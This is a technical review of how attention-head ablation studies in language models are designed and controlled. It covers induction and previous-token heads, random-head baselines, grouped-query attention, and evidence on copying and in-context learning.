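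A programming error can also remove the wrong thing. GPT-2 places the outputs of a layer's 12 heads side by side and then multiplies them by a single matrix, which mixes them. To remove one head, a researcher must zero its slice before this multiplication. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a slice afterwards, which deletes an arbitrary mixture of all the heads' contributions. Across the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the effects measured by the wrong and right methods had a correlation of 0.057, and their lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

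### Ablations that preserve or block attention patterns

Removing a head can change where later heads attend as well as what they copy. Olsson and colleagues separate the two effects with pattern-preserving ablation. They run the model once and save every attention pattern. They then run it again with one head's output set to zero and every pattern fixed at its saved values. Later heads attend where they did before, so removing the head can change the model's output only through what the head writes directly to the output or through the values that later heads compute from what it writes.

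Pattern-preserving ablation is a reasonable test for induction heads and name-movers, which copy a token to the output. It is a poor test for previous-token heads, which act through an induction head's keys, and for S-inhibition heads, which act through the name-movers' queries. Both could look useless because the test holds later heads' attention patterns fixed. Full ablation lets those patterns change, so comparing the two results shows how much of a head's effect passes through later heads' attention.

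Attention knockout blocks a candidate head from attending to chosen tokens but lets it attend to any others. *Back to the Question* (2026) does this by setting the corresponding entries of the attention mask to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes those attention weights exactly zero. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (Crosbie and Shutova, 2024) applies knockout to heads with high induction scores. It blocks attention only to tokens that followed earlier tokens similar to the current one, and compares the drop in performance with that from mean-ablating the whole head.

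The most direct way to check whether a head's characteristic attention pattern makes it useful is to compare blocking the pattern with removing the head. If blocking the pattern reduces the model's performance as much as removing the head does, the pattern probably accounts for the head's contribution. If it reduces performance much less, the head probably matters for some other reason.

But knockout also changes the weights it doesn't block, because softmax makes the remaining weights add up to one. In the "lamp seven oak" example, the second "lamp" gives 0.60 of its attention to the first "seven" and 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10 to the other tokens. Blocking the 0.60 raises the others to 0.50, 0.25 and 0.25. The head then writes two and a half times as much information from each of those tokens, which can itself cause damage.

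Information can get around a block in a single layer, so *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task* (2024) blocks connections in two layers at once. Knockouts also need controls, and for these *Deneb-Vritra* (2026) blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers.

### One head or a group?

Ablating heads one at a time can badly underestimate what they do together. Xu trained a small model, with 51 million parameters, on simple stories into which a retrieval task had been mixed: the text gives a code word and later asks for it. Four heads in the first layer attend strongly to the code word. Zero-ablating them gave these results:

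| Heads ablated | Retrieval accuracy | Loss on ordinary stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3% | 1.706 |
| 0.3 | 83.1% | 1.712 |
| 0.6 | 80.7% | 1.740 |
| 0.14 | 77.2% | 1.715 |
| 0.15 | 59.6% | 1.725 |
| All four | 15.1% | 1.823 |
| Four other heads in the layer | 84.7% | 1.802 |
| All 16 heads in the layer | 12.9% | 3.963 |

The four single-head drops add up to about 37 percentage points, but removing all four heads together causes a drop of 69. When only one head is missing, the others can evidently make up for much of the loss. Some models also have backup heads that change their behaviour after an ablation, a form of self-repair that a later section covers. Olsson and colleagues also caution that the model rescales the residual stream before computing the logits. If two heads do similar things, this rescaling can hide the loss of one.

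If a group contains a name-mover and a negative name-mover, their effects partly cancel when they are ablated together, so the group may look unimportant although both heads matter. It is therefore worth ablating heads individually as well as in groups.

The last two rows of the table are controls. Removing four other heads from the same layer does not reduce retrieval accuracy, so the drop is specific to the chosen four. Removing the whole layer gives an upper bound on the contribution of its heads. Removing only the chosen four produces 97% of the whole-layer drop, so removing the other twelve as well adds very little.

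The last column measures general damage to the model. Removing the four retrieval heads raises the loss on ordinary stories by 0.117, only slightly more than the 0.096 for the four control heads. Removing the whole layer raises it by 2.257. Accuracy is nearly the same whether the retrieval heads or the whole layer is removed, but only removing the whole layer severely damages the model's general ability to predict text.

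### When a large drop proves nothing

Suppose a search for duplicate-token heads in a new model returns four candidates, all in the first layer. The model gets 92% of IOI sentences right. With the four candidates ablated, it gets 30% right, a drop of 62 points that looks decisive. The researcher then ablates four other first-layer heads, chosen at random, and repeats this five times:

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Drop in points |
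|---|---|---|
| Four candidates | 30% | 62 |
| Random draw 1 | 38% | 54 |
| Random draw 2 | 33% | 59 |
| Random draw 3 | 52% | 40 |
| Random draw 4 | 28% | 64 |
| Random draw 5 | 41% | 51 |

The random draws lower accuracy by about 54 points on average, with a standard deviation of about 9. The candidates' 62-point drop is less than one standard deviation above that average, and one of the random draws caused a larger drop. This experiment shows that the model depends on its first layer, but it is almost no evidence that these four heads detect duplicates. The candidates' drop would have been strong evidence if the random draws had left accuracy at around 90%.

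Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tested five candidate heads in OLMo 1B on continuing sequences such as the days of the week. Ablating them cut accuracy by 81 points. Ablating five random heads from the same layer cut it by 41, which made the candidates look twice as important. Over ten random draws, however, the drop averaged 57.5 points, with a standard deviation of 18.1. All five candidates were in the first layer, where heads process the raw input and removing almost any five does great harm. The candidates may still do the job, but comparing them with random heads from that layer can't show it.

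A single draw of random heads can mislead in either direction. When Xu ablated random heads in Pythia 1B as a control for 11 induction candidates, the first draw raised accuracy on the induction task from 4% to 36%. Eight more draws gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28%, with an average of 8%. Xu could not find a consistent cause. In OLMo 1B, nine draws all gave accuracies between 0.75% and 1.95%, close to the baseline of 1%. One draw would have been enough there, but a researcher can't know this without making several.

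The number of draws also limits how strong the evidence can be. Huang estimates the probability of a result at least this large arising by chance as

p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

where B is the number of random draws and k is the number that match or exceed the candidates' effect. In the invented example, p is 2/6, or 0.33. Ten draws can never give a value below 0.09, and reaching the conventional 0.05 takes at least 19.

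To save compute, Huang ablates every head once and makes each of the 1,000 draws by averaging the effects for a random set of heads. This method cannot detect heads that matter only in combination. Huang also chooses the heads on one half of the examples and tests them on the other half, because the five largest of 144 measured effects will be large partly by luck. Choosing candidates by attention pattern avoids most of this problem, because they aren't chosen for the effect of removing them.

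### Accuracy, logit difference and loss

The measured effect also depends on the score. Top-1 accuracy is the share of cases in which the right token has the highest logit. It is easy to interpret but insensitive when the model almost always succeeds or fails. GPT-2 small gets 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic examples, so no ablation could lower its arithmetic accuracy.

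Suppose the logits for "Mary" and "John" are 14 and 10, and all other tokens have much lower logits. An ablation changes the two logits to 12.5 and 11.5. "Mary" is still the top answer, but the logit difference has fallen from 4 to 1, and the probability of "Mary" has fallen from 98% to 73%. If the ablation had this effect on every sentence, accuracy would stay at 100% while the logit difference fell by three-quarters. In both OLMoE and OLMo, Xu found effects on the logit difference but not on accuracy, as a later section describes.

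Logit difference measures this change, but it depends only on the logits of the two names. Suppose "the" has a logit of 13, and a different ablation lowers both names' logits by 3, to 11 and 7. The difference between them is still 4, although the model's top answer is now "the".

Loss, the negative log-probability of the correct next token, would reflect both changes, but it cannot show whether the model confused the names or became less certain overall. Averaging can also hide damage, because the average stays the same if an ablation raises the loss on half of the examples and lowers it equally on the rest. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, therefore prefer to average the absolute change on each example. For IOI, it makes sense to report accuracy and logit difference together, with loss on ordinary text as a separate check.

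### When heads share keys and values

In the GPT-2 and Pythia models, each head computes its own queries, keys and values. Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one set of keys and values to save memory. Each query head still has its own attention pattern and output weights.

When query heads share a key-value unit, it is less clear what "removing one head" means. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) points out that zeroing one query head's output leaves the other heads' contributions to the layer unchanged. But ablating the shared key-value unit disables the whole group.

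*Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models, which use grouped-query attention. In each model, Venkatesh ablated heads in order of importance until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. On IOI, this took one head in every Qwen model and two to five in the Pythia models. Venkatesh concludes that grouped-query attention concentrates circuits in very few heads and so makes large models easier to study.

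However, one ablation in Qwen removes a shared unit and disables six or seven query heads. Counting query heads reverses the comparison:

| Model | Ablations needed on IOI | Query heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 2 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 7 |

The ranking of individual heads shows the same problem. In each Qwen model, the top five IOI heads have consecutive numbers and belong to a single group, for example heads 0.6 to 0.10 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. We would expect this if each head were credited with the damage done by removing its whole group.

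General damage could also explain the results for the two larger Qwen models, where the critical unit is in the first layer. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from a middle layer, which did no harm, but the OLMo result shows why a first-layer candidate needs a first-layer control. He reports no check on ordinary text. The same first-layer units are also the critical ones for recalling facts, such as the capital of France. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing one unit reverses the model's preference between the names and cuts factual accuracy to 1.7%. A unit that both tasks depend on this heavily is more likely to handle basic input processing than to contain an IOI circuit.

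The six models' starting logit differences on IOI are also low, ranging from 0.29 to 1.37, compared with 4.00 for Pythia 1B in Xu's study. With baselines this low, a small drop can count as 80% damage.

The method therefore seems to explain much of the concentration on IOI. It explains the factual recall result less easily, because on a shared set of facts the Pythia models need 50 to 135 ablations, far more than the six or seven query heads in a Qwen unit. But that result also comes largely from the first layer, and Venkatesh acknowledges that the two families differ in training data and tokenizer as well as architecture. Ablating each Qwen query head separately, or removing Pythia heads in groups of six or seven, would make the comparison fairer. When matching heads, each ablation should remove the output of a single query head, because the pattern score also describes a single query head.

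### From importance to role

Even a well-controlled ablation shows only that a model needs a head. In Huang's copying task, GPT-2 small reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and must predict the fourth. Induction heads do exactly this kind of copying. Yet none of the five heads whose ablation had the largest effects (0.0, 0.7, 0.10, 1.3 and 11.0) is among the induction heads that Wang and colleagues identified.

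On held-out examples, ablating one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which cuts the probability by about a third. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered it by 0.051 on average, and none of the 1,000 random draws had an effect as large as the candidates'. But the candidates' effect was not reliably larger on copying than on arithmetic (p = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun), and Huang does not claim that they perform induction. Four of the five are in the first two layers and Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the effect may come from removing constants that later layers need.

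A head can matter for many tasks without having a special role in any of them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found three heads in Llama-3.2-3B that belong to the circuits for all six tasks it studied. Head 4.10 is an attention sink. Head 15.18 puts 47% of its attention on the names in IOI, so a search for name-movers might well select it, and ablating it would probably lower performance on IOI. But the same head also puts 34% of its attention on the digits in addition problems.

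To show that a candidate has the same role as the original head, researchers need to test its connections. Path patching, the method Wang and colleagues used to trace the IOI circuit, can do this. To test whether a previous-token candidate supplies an induction head's keys, a researcher would:

1. run the model normally and save its activations;
2. run it with the candidate's output replaced, and save the keys that the induction head now computes;
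3. run the original input again with only those keys inserted, and measure how the induction head's attention and the model's prediction change.

Ordinary ablation of the candidate would also affect every other head that reads its output, whereas this test changes only the induction head's keys. A candidate S-inhibition head needs the equivalent test on the name-movers' queries. It passes if the name-movers attend less to "Mary" when the connection is altered.

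Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used path patching to test the standard account of induction in a two-layer model without MLPs. They had identified one previous-token head and two induction heads by their attention patterns. Under the standard account, the induction heads' keys come from the previous-token head, while their queries and values come directly from the current and attended tokens. They replaced the information reaching the induction heads by any other route with information from random text. In their scoring, 100% means the loss on every token stays the same, and 0% means the account does no better than assuming the induction heads are irrelevant.

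| What the account covers | Standard account | Revised account |
|---|---|---|
| Keys | 53% | 56% |
| Queries | 49% | 73% |
| Values | 64% | 86% |
| All three | 28% | 49% |

The revised account also lets first-layer heads pass on information about the token at their own position, and for the keys it lets any first-layer head carry information about the previous token. These changes help a lot with queries and values but very little with keys, which apparently also depend on tokens further back. The induction heads use the connection from the previous-token head, but they also use other information, even in a very small model whose heads show the expected patterns. A previous-token candidate in a larger model therefore shouldn't have to account for all of an induction head's keys to count as a match, since the previous-token head in this two-layer model doesn't account for all of them either.

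## Do induction and previous-token heads do the same work in other models?

Copying a sequence that has already appeared is the narrowest task researchers associate with induction heads, so it is the easiest test of whether heads with the induction pattern have the expected function. In most of the models tested so far, removing enough high-scoring heads damages copying much more than removing random heads does. But the number of heads that must be removed varies widely between models, and some of the models could hardly copy to begin with.

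### Small circuits on a task that models mostly fail

Xu looked for small task circuits in models with 51 million to 7 billion total parameters. Xu tested the six models below on the sequences described earlier, which end by repeating the first token of a random pair A B. A model succeeds if its top prediction is B. A dash means Xu gives no random control for that ablation.

| Model | Heads removed | Accuracy intact | Accuracy after removal | After removing random heads |
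|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (retrained copy) | 6 | 16.1% | 0.85% | 10.6% |
| Pythia 160M | 2 | 4.7% | 0.05% | – |
| Pythia 410M | 11 | 3.7% | 0.0% | – |
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

The six heads removed from GPT-2 are three induction heads and three previous-token heads. The heads removed from the other models all have high induction scores. Xu concludes that a small induction circuit is causally necessary in every model tested.

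The last three models, however, get only 1% to 5% of the sequences right with all heads intact. Removing the induction heads reduces OLMo's correct answers from 20 to one out of 2,000. Picking a token at random from earlier in each 256-token sequence would give about eight. Removing three random heads changes OLMo's count by more, raising it from 20 to 44. These ablations show that the models' few correct answers depend on the induction heads, but they can't show that the heads are necessary when the models copy well, because the models almost never copy well on this task.

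A further problem with OLMoE is that removing four random heads from the same layers reduced its accuracy by nearly three-quarters. Xu attributes this to other heads in those layers that also take part in induction. That may be right, but the draw could also have been unlucky. In nine random draws matched to a larger set of OLMoE candidates, accuracy never fell below 3.85%.

For OLMoE, Xu's test on ordinary web text is more convincing than the artificial test. It covers only places where the next token appeared earlier in the passage. Removing the four induction heads reduced accuracy there 7.5 times as much as removing random heads, and reduced the correct token's logit 13.5 times as much. A model can often predict a repeated word without copying it, so this test isolates copying less well than the artificial one, but its result doesn't depend on a handful of successes.

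The size of the circuit also varies. In OLMo, removing two heads does as much damage as removing any larger set. In Pythia 1B, removing three heads eliminates 94% of the accuracy and removing six eliminates 99%, but accuracy reaches zero only after eleven are removed. In Pythia 410M, accuracy is still 0.85% after removing three heads and 0.10% after removing eight.

### The same task, different heads

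The previous section described a 51-million-parameter model in which four first-layer heads retrieve a code word from earlier in a story. Xu trained that architecture six times, changing only the random seed, and all six models learned the task. To find the responsible heads, Xu measured how varied each head's output was over 2,000 prompts, expressed as the effective number of directions it covered. In the first model this number jumped from about 2 to more than 20 for four heads, just as the model learned to retrieve code words. The same measure pointed to different heads in each model:

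| Seed | Heads |
|---|---|
| 42 | 0.3, 0.6, 0.14, 0.15 |
| 271 | 6.1, 6.10, 7.9, 7.15 |
| 149 | 6.2, 6.5, 6.6, 6.7, 7.13 |
| 256 | 5.10, 6.2, 6.4, 7.6, 7.13 |
| 123 | 5.5, 6.5, 6.11, 7.2, 7.4, 7.13 |
| 314 | 5.7, 5.14, 5.15, 7.0, 7.5 |

The first model retrieves the code word in its first layer, while the other five seem to retrieve it in their last three layers. This difference in depth is more surprising than the difference in head numbers.

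In the seed-42 model, scoring heads by their attention to the code word would have identified the same four heads. They give it 14% to 27% of their attention, while no other head in that layer gives it more than about 6%. Xu reports this check only for that model, so the results for the other five models show where the heads are but not whether they have the same attention pattern.

Xu also tested each model by removing the heads identified in the other. Removing the seed-271 heads from the fully trained seed-42 model left its accuracy at 99.5%, while removing its own four heads cut accuracy to 17.3%. The seed-271 model was 52.6% accurate at the time of the test, and its accuracy fell to 27.3% without its own heads and to 25.1% without the four seed-42 heads.

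Xu infers that both models use heads 0.3, 0.6, 0.14 and 0.15. That would be an unlikely coincidence, because head numbers are arbitrary and there are 1,820 ways to choose four heads from a layer of 16. A simpler explanation is that the seed-271 model performs worse when it loses any four first-layer heads. The experiment drew its random heads only from the last two layers, so it can't rule this out. The swap between these two models therefore isn't good evidence that they share a circuit, and the first model's list of heads would not have helped find the late heads in the second.

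A head's function can also change during a single training run. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, scored every head in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE at intervals during training. In each model, Xu compared the first heads to pass the induction threshold with those above it at the end. Only about a third of the heads in the two sets combined were in both. OLMo gained induction heads without losing any, but the scores of OLMoE's two strongest early induction heads fell from 165 and 156 times the baseline to 3 and 1 times.

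Heads that lost the induction pattern still contributed to induction if they became duplicate-token heads, but not if they became attention sinks. An induction score measured at the end of training therefore misses part of the circuit. The duplicate-token heads' contribution fits the second induction mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw in GPT-2, which relies on a similar kind of head.

The retrained GPT-2 was more stable. Xu found the same five induction heads in it before and after the training data switched from one collection of web text to another, although training on the second collection was short and the two collections are similar.

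### How much copying do the top five heads account for?

Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, uses a copying test that most models handle much better. (This is Richard Zhe Wang, not the first author of the IOI study.) Each prompt contains 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy of them. The score is the induction gain:

induction gain = average loss on the first block − average loss on the second block

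Random tokens are unpredictable the first time, so a lower loss on the second block must come from using the first. In GPT-2 small, the loss is 12.61 nats (units based on natural logarithms) on the first block and 0.21 on the second, and the difference is an induction gain of 12.40. Wang mean-ablated the five heads with the highest induction scores. The losses became 12.51 and 7.65, so the gain fell by 60.8%, to 4.86. Ablating five random heads from the same layers typically reduced it by 0.5%.

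To find the rest of the circuit, Wang used the model's weights. For every pair of heads in different layers, a coupling coefficient measures how well what the earlier head writes lines up with what the later head reads:

C = ‖R · W‖ / (‖R‖ · ‖W‖)

Here W is the earlier head's OV matrix, R is the matrix through which the later head reads the residual stream, and the bars denote a matrix's overall size. The coefficient runs from 0 to 1. Wang kept the pairs with unusually high coefficients and sorted the heads into communities with a clustering algorithm. In GPT-2 small, all five top induction heads fell into one community of 30. Removing that community eliminated 94.7% of the induction gain.

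The table gives the share of the induction gain destroyed in each of Wang's six models. The random sets in the last column are as large as the community and contain none of its heads.

| Model | Total heads | Top five removed | Community size | Community without its top-five heads | Whole community | Random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 144 | 60.8% | 30 | 72.9% | 94.7% | 2.4% |
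| GPT-2 medium | 384 | 4.7% | 47 | 75.4% | 93.4% | 2.0% |
| GPT-2 large | 720 | 3.6% | 184 | 102.0% | 108.5% | 23.9% |
| GPT-Neo 125M | 144 | 63.7% | 32 | 100.5% | 101.3% | 63.5% |
| Pythia 160M | 144 | 60.0% | 25 | 92.1% | 86.2% | 6.9% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 41.3% | 443 | 96.9% | 97.1% | 2.9% |

GPT-Neo's high figures are weak evidence, because removing random heads also destroys most of its copying. Wang treats this as a caveat. In GPT-2 large, ablating the whole community does so much general damage that the model predicts the second block worse than the first. Its loss on ordinary text rises by 4.8 nats, compared with about 0.5 for the community in GPT-2 small.

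The Pythia 2.8B community includes 43% of the model's heads, so it is hardly a small circuit. But when Wang removed 443 of the 581 heads outside it, the model lost only 2.9% of the induction gain. The heads that matter for copying are almost certainly inside the community, though many of the other heads in it may be irrelevant.

The top-five figures look like a poor result for induction scores, but the choice of measure affects this impression. Loss is logarithmic, and a model can retain much of its induction gain while failing to copy. Converting the average loss on the second block into a typical probability for the right token (strictly, a geometric mean) gives:

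| Model | Intact | Top five removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 81% | 0.05% |
| GPT-2 medium | 82% | 54% |
| GPT-2 large | 79% | 55% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 66% | 0.4% |

In GPT-2 small, the five heads account for 60.8% of the induction gain. Without them, the right token typically has a probability of only 1 in 2,000, so the remaining gain is mostly the difference between two very small probabilities. The model could still copy some tokens well without the average showing it. Even so, GPT-2 small and Pythia 2.8B clearly depend on their top five heads, while GPT-2 medium and large do not.

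The figures for GPT-2 medium and large may be low because other heads compensate, or because these models have more than five induction heads. Xu had to remove eleven heads to eliminate induction in Pythia 410M, which has as many heads as GPT-2 medium. Wang always removes five and doesn't test every head above a given score, so the low figures can't distinguish between the two explanations.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the broader test, which zeroed all induction heads while models predicted artificial token sequences whose structure they had to learn from the context. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and dropped sharply but stayed above chance in a model with 3 billion. Removing the same number of randomly chosen non-induction heads had little or no effect.

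Removing a single head is a much weaker test, even when that head has a near-perfect score. In *Reading Without a Reader*, Saldaña Ulloa (2026) found a head with an induction score of at least 0.869 in each of eight small models. Removing the top head significantly reduced copying in Meta's OPT-125M, Pythia 160M and Pythia 410M, but the effect was weak or non-significant in the GPT-2 models. Across the eight models, those with higher top scores tended to benefit more from context, but with so few models, the correlation of 0.57 could easily be due to chance.

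The number of heads with high induction scores also doesn't reliably indicate how well a model copies. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) compares ordinary models with models that have a separate copying component. On sequences of 128 tokens, the ordinary models had 13 to 15 heads with induction scores above 0.3, while the models with the copying component had 4 but copied better.

MLPs also contribute to induction. Saldaña Ulloa found that removing the MLP from the top induction head's layer impaired copying at least as much as removing the head itself. Wang ranked individual MLP neurons by how strongly their outputs couple to the top five induction heads. In GPT-2 small, removing the top 1,000 neurons, which are 2.7% of the total, eliminated 19.5% of the induction gain, compared with 0.1% for random neurons. Removing the top 100 eliminated less than 1%, so the MLP contribution is spread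 over many neurons.

Wang also reduced copying without removing any heads, by deleting two residual-stream directions that carry much more information about position than about content. This eliminated 82% to 96% of the induction gain in six models, but also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.3 to 9.7 nats. Removing the top five heads of GPT-2 small raised that loss by only 0.09 nats, so the effect of removing heads is much more specific to copying.

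### Recalling lists in larger models

Bajaj and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on serial recall, the task of reproducing items in their original order. In the first experiment, each model read 500 common words in random order, then a repeat of one from the middle. The researchers measured the probability the model gave to the word that had followed it in the list. They removed up to 300 heads, starting with those with the highest induction scores, or the same number of random heads from outside the top 300. The table shows results for the base models, before instruction tuning.

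| Model | Intact | 100 induction heads removed | 100 random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.93% |
| Mistral | 0.06% | 0.01% | 0.09% |
| Qwen | 0.17% | 0.03% | 0.27% |
| Gemma | 7.13% | 0.21% | 0.48% |

This test has the same weakness as Xu's. Spreading the probability evenly over the 500 words would give each one 0.2%, so three of the four base models had almost no serial recall to lose. Gemma had some to lose, but removing 100 random heads from it was nearly as damaging as removing 100 induction heads. The difference is clearer with 30 heads removed. The probability was then 0.2% without the induction heads and 2.2% without the random ones. Instruction-tuned Mistral gives better evidence. Its probability was 4.3% without the top induction head and 1.4% without the top 100, but 6.9% without 100 random heads.

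The second experiment used a task that some of the models could do almost perfectly. The prompt contained lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy the final list. Mistral and Gemma did not learn the task reliably, so Bajaj and colleagues tested only Llama and Qwen. The figures below are the probability that the model follows a letter with the next one in the list. In each pair of figures, the first is for induction heads and the second for random heads.

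| Heads removed | Llama, base | Qwen, base | Qwen, instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 10 | 0.75 / 0.95 | 0.80 / 0.95 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 25 | 0.54 / 0.46 | 0.57 / 0.95 | 0.91 / 0.99 |
| 50 | 0.64 / 0.80 | 0.00 / 0.60 | 0.00 / 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.08 / 0.17 | 0.25 / 0.00 |

Copying in the fourth model, instruction-tuned Llama, fell from 0.98 to 0.28 when its top 50 induction heads were removed, but only to 0.90 when 50 random heads were removed. The contrast is sharpest in instruction-tuned Qwen, where copying stopped completely without the induction heads and remained perfect without the random ones. The result for base Llama is much less clear, and removing 25 random heads did slightly more damage than removing 25 induction heads. With 100 heads removed, most of the models had lost so much of their copying ability that the comparison means little.

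These results extend the link between induction scores and copying to models with seven or eight billion parameters. But 50 heads is a large group, and instruction-tuned Qwen still copied perfectly without its ten highest-scoring heads. Bajaj and colleagues also don't mention matching the random heads to the induction heads by layer, so some of the difference could come from which layers the induction heads are in. In the word experiment, they found that removing heads from only the upper or lower half of the model had less effect than removing the same number from the whole model, which suggests that the relevant heads are spread across many layers.

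### Previous-token heads

Previous-token heads appear at least as reliably as induction heads, but researchers have tested their function much less often. Trott looked for them in Pythia models of four sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with nine random seeds for each size. At 16 points in training, he ran each model on English stories and averaged each head's attention to the preceding token.

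The score of the highest-scoring head in each model began to climb at around training step 1,000, after about two billion tokens. In larger models, it started to climb slightly earlier, rose more steeply and reached a higher peak. The curves were still very similar, with an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds and 0.95 between models of different sizes.

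The depth of these heads was less predictable. In the 14M model, the strongest heads appeared in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others. Across sizes, Trott found some evidence that scores peaked in the middle layers and fell in later ones. In his framework, previous-token heads have strong developmental correspondence but limited positional correspondence.

Trott acknowledges that he did not remove any heads or otherwise test their causal role. His curves also track the highest score at each point in training, whichever head it belongs to, so a smooth curve could hide a change in which head scores highest. The study shows that the pattern recurs at the expected point in training, but not that the heads pass information to induction heads, the role the standard account gives them.

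Xu tested that role by removing eight or nine previous-token heads from each of the three billion-parameter models and measuring accuracy on the induction task. Accuracy fell from 4.05% to zero in Pythia 1B, from 1.00% to zero in OLMo and from 4.80% to 0.30% in OLMoE. The low baselines are a problem here too, but the controls are a bigger problem. Xu reports accuracies of 4.40%, 2.20% and 1.30% after removing random heads, the same as in the induction-head experiment. Xu almost certainly reused the controls from that experiment, which removed only three or four heads, from the induction heads' layers. Most of the previous-token heads are in the first four layers, so these controls don't match them.

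OLMo's strongest previous-token head is 11.10, with a selectivity of 10,477, compared with 654 for the runner-up. But the two heads that account for all of OLMo's measured induction, 2.11 and 4.12, can't rely on it, because a head in layer 11 can't affect layers 2 and 4. They could rely on weaker previous-token heads in layers 0 and 1 instead.

GPT-2 small provides better evidence of the connection. In Wang's map, head 4.11, one of the two previous-token heads in the IOI circuit, has the strongest coupling to the keys of all five top induction heads. Removing it alone destroys only 1.9% of the induction gain, and removing the 24 other community heads outside the top five destroys 13.5%. Removing all 25 destroys 72.9%, even though the five induction heads are still in place. Apparently the other heads can compensate for the loss of 4.11, so testing it alone would have missed most of its contribution.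 The retrained GPT-2 may have similar redundancy, since removing any one of the three previous-token heads that Xu tested there lowered accuracy by at most one percentage point, compared with 5 to 10 points for each induction head.

*Induction in Both Directions* (2026) provides some of the most specific evidence, from small masked diffusion language models, which fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. These models have both previous-token heads and next-token heads, which attend one step forward. In a representative model, removing the first-layer head of either type reduced induction much more than removing any other head in that layer. When the text before a gap pointed to one answer and the text after it to another, removing either head shifted the prediction towards the answer the other head favoured. General damage to the model would be unlikely to cause these opposite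 shifts.

The largest model in which researchers have tested this role is Gemma-2 9B, on a task other than copying. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), the model sees additions whose answers are all one too high and learns to make the same error, using a circuit that resembles induction. Ablating the circuit's previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition, so this removed the pattern the model had picked up from the prompt and left its arithmetic largely intact.

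## Do induction heads also drive learning from examples in the prompt?

Researchers often look for induction heads because they expect them to do much more than copy repeated sequences. Olsson and colleagues proposed that, even in large transformers, induction heads account for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use information in its prompt without any change to its weights. If so, a high induction score in a new model would also identify the heads that let it learn from examples. Later experiments support the proposal fairly well for tasks whose answers appear in the prompt, but much less for other tasks.

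### The original claim

There are two common ways to measure in-context learning. Few-shot accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right after seeing a few worked examples. Olsson and colleagues instead measured how much easier text becomes to predict as the context grows:

in-context learning score = average loss at token 50 − average loss at token 500

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training. In models with more than one layer, the score jumped from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 early in training, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models, which can't contain the standard induction circuit, never improved much. When the researchers changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, one-layer models improved too, and deeper models improved earlier.

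The strongest evidence in "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" comes from ablations, which were done only in small models. In those with only attention layers, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context learning. The paper presents the evidence as weaker for small models with MLPs, because attention and MLP layers can also work together to produce in-context learning. It reports no ablations for its full-scale models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

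For those models, Olsson and colleagues relied on the similar training curves and a few examples. One head with a prefix-matching score of 0.85 also tracked a sentence through its English, French and German versions. Another attended to earlier items of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal. These examples show that a head with the induction pattern can also do something more abstract, but not that the model depends on this. Olsson and colleagues also suggested that the jump might instead occur because heads in different layers begin to work together in many ways at once, with induction only one of them.

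### Ablations in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B

Crosbie and Shutova tested the claim on few-shot accuracy in two larger models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked heads by prefix matching alone and mean-ablated the top 1% (about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2) or the top 3% (about 31 and 69). As controls, they ablated random heads from the same layers.

Most of their tasks use meaningless labels. In one, the model must label a letter sequence "Foo" if it alternates, like X H X H, and "Bar" if it is random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal is "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession is "Bar". The table shows accuracy with ten examples in the prompt, where guessing gives 50%. "Pattern blocked" means the heads are not removed but can't attend to tokens that followed similar tokens earlier.

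| Intervention | Llama, letters | Llama, words | InternLM2, letters | InternLM2, words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.3% | 99.4% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
| Top 1% removed | 59.7% | 96.2% | 73.4% | 90.0% |
| Top 1%, pattern blocked | 65.3% | 97.3% | 72.1% | 88.2% |
| Random 1% removed | 85.9% | 99.3% | 86.9% | 94.6% |
| Top 3% removed | 51.5% | 69.4% | 72.5% | 89.1% |
| Top 3%, pattern blocked | 58.7% | 82.2% | 61.2% | 83.3% |
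| Random 3% removed | 79.7% | 98.3% | 84.1% | 96.3% |

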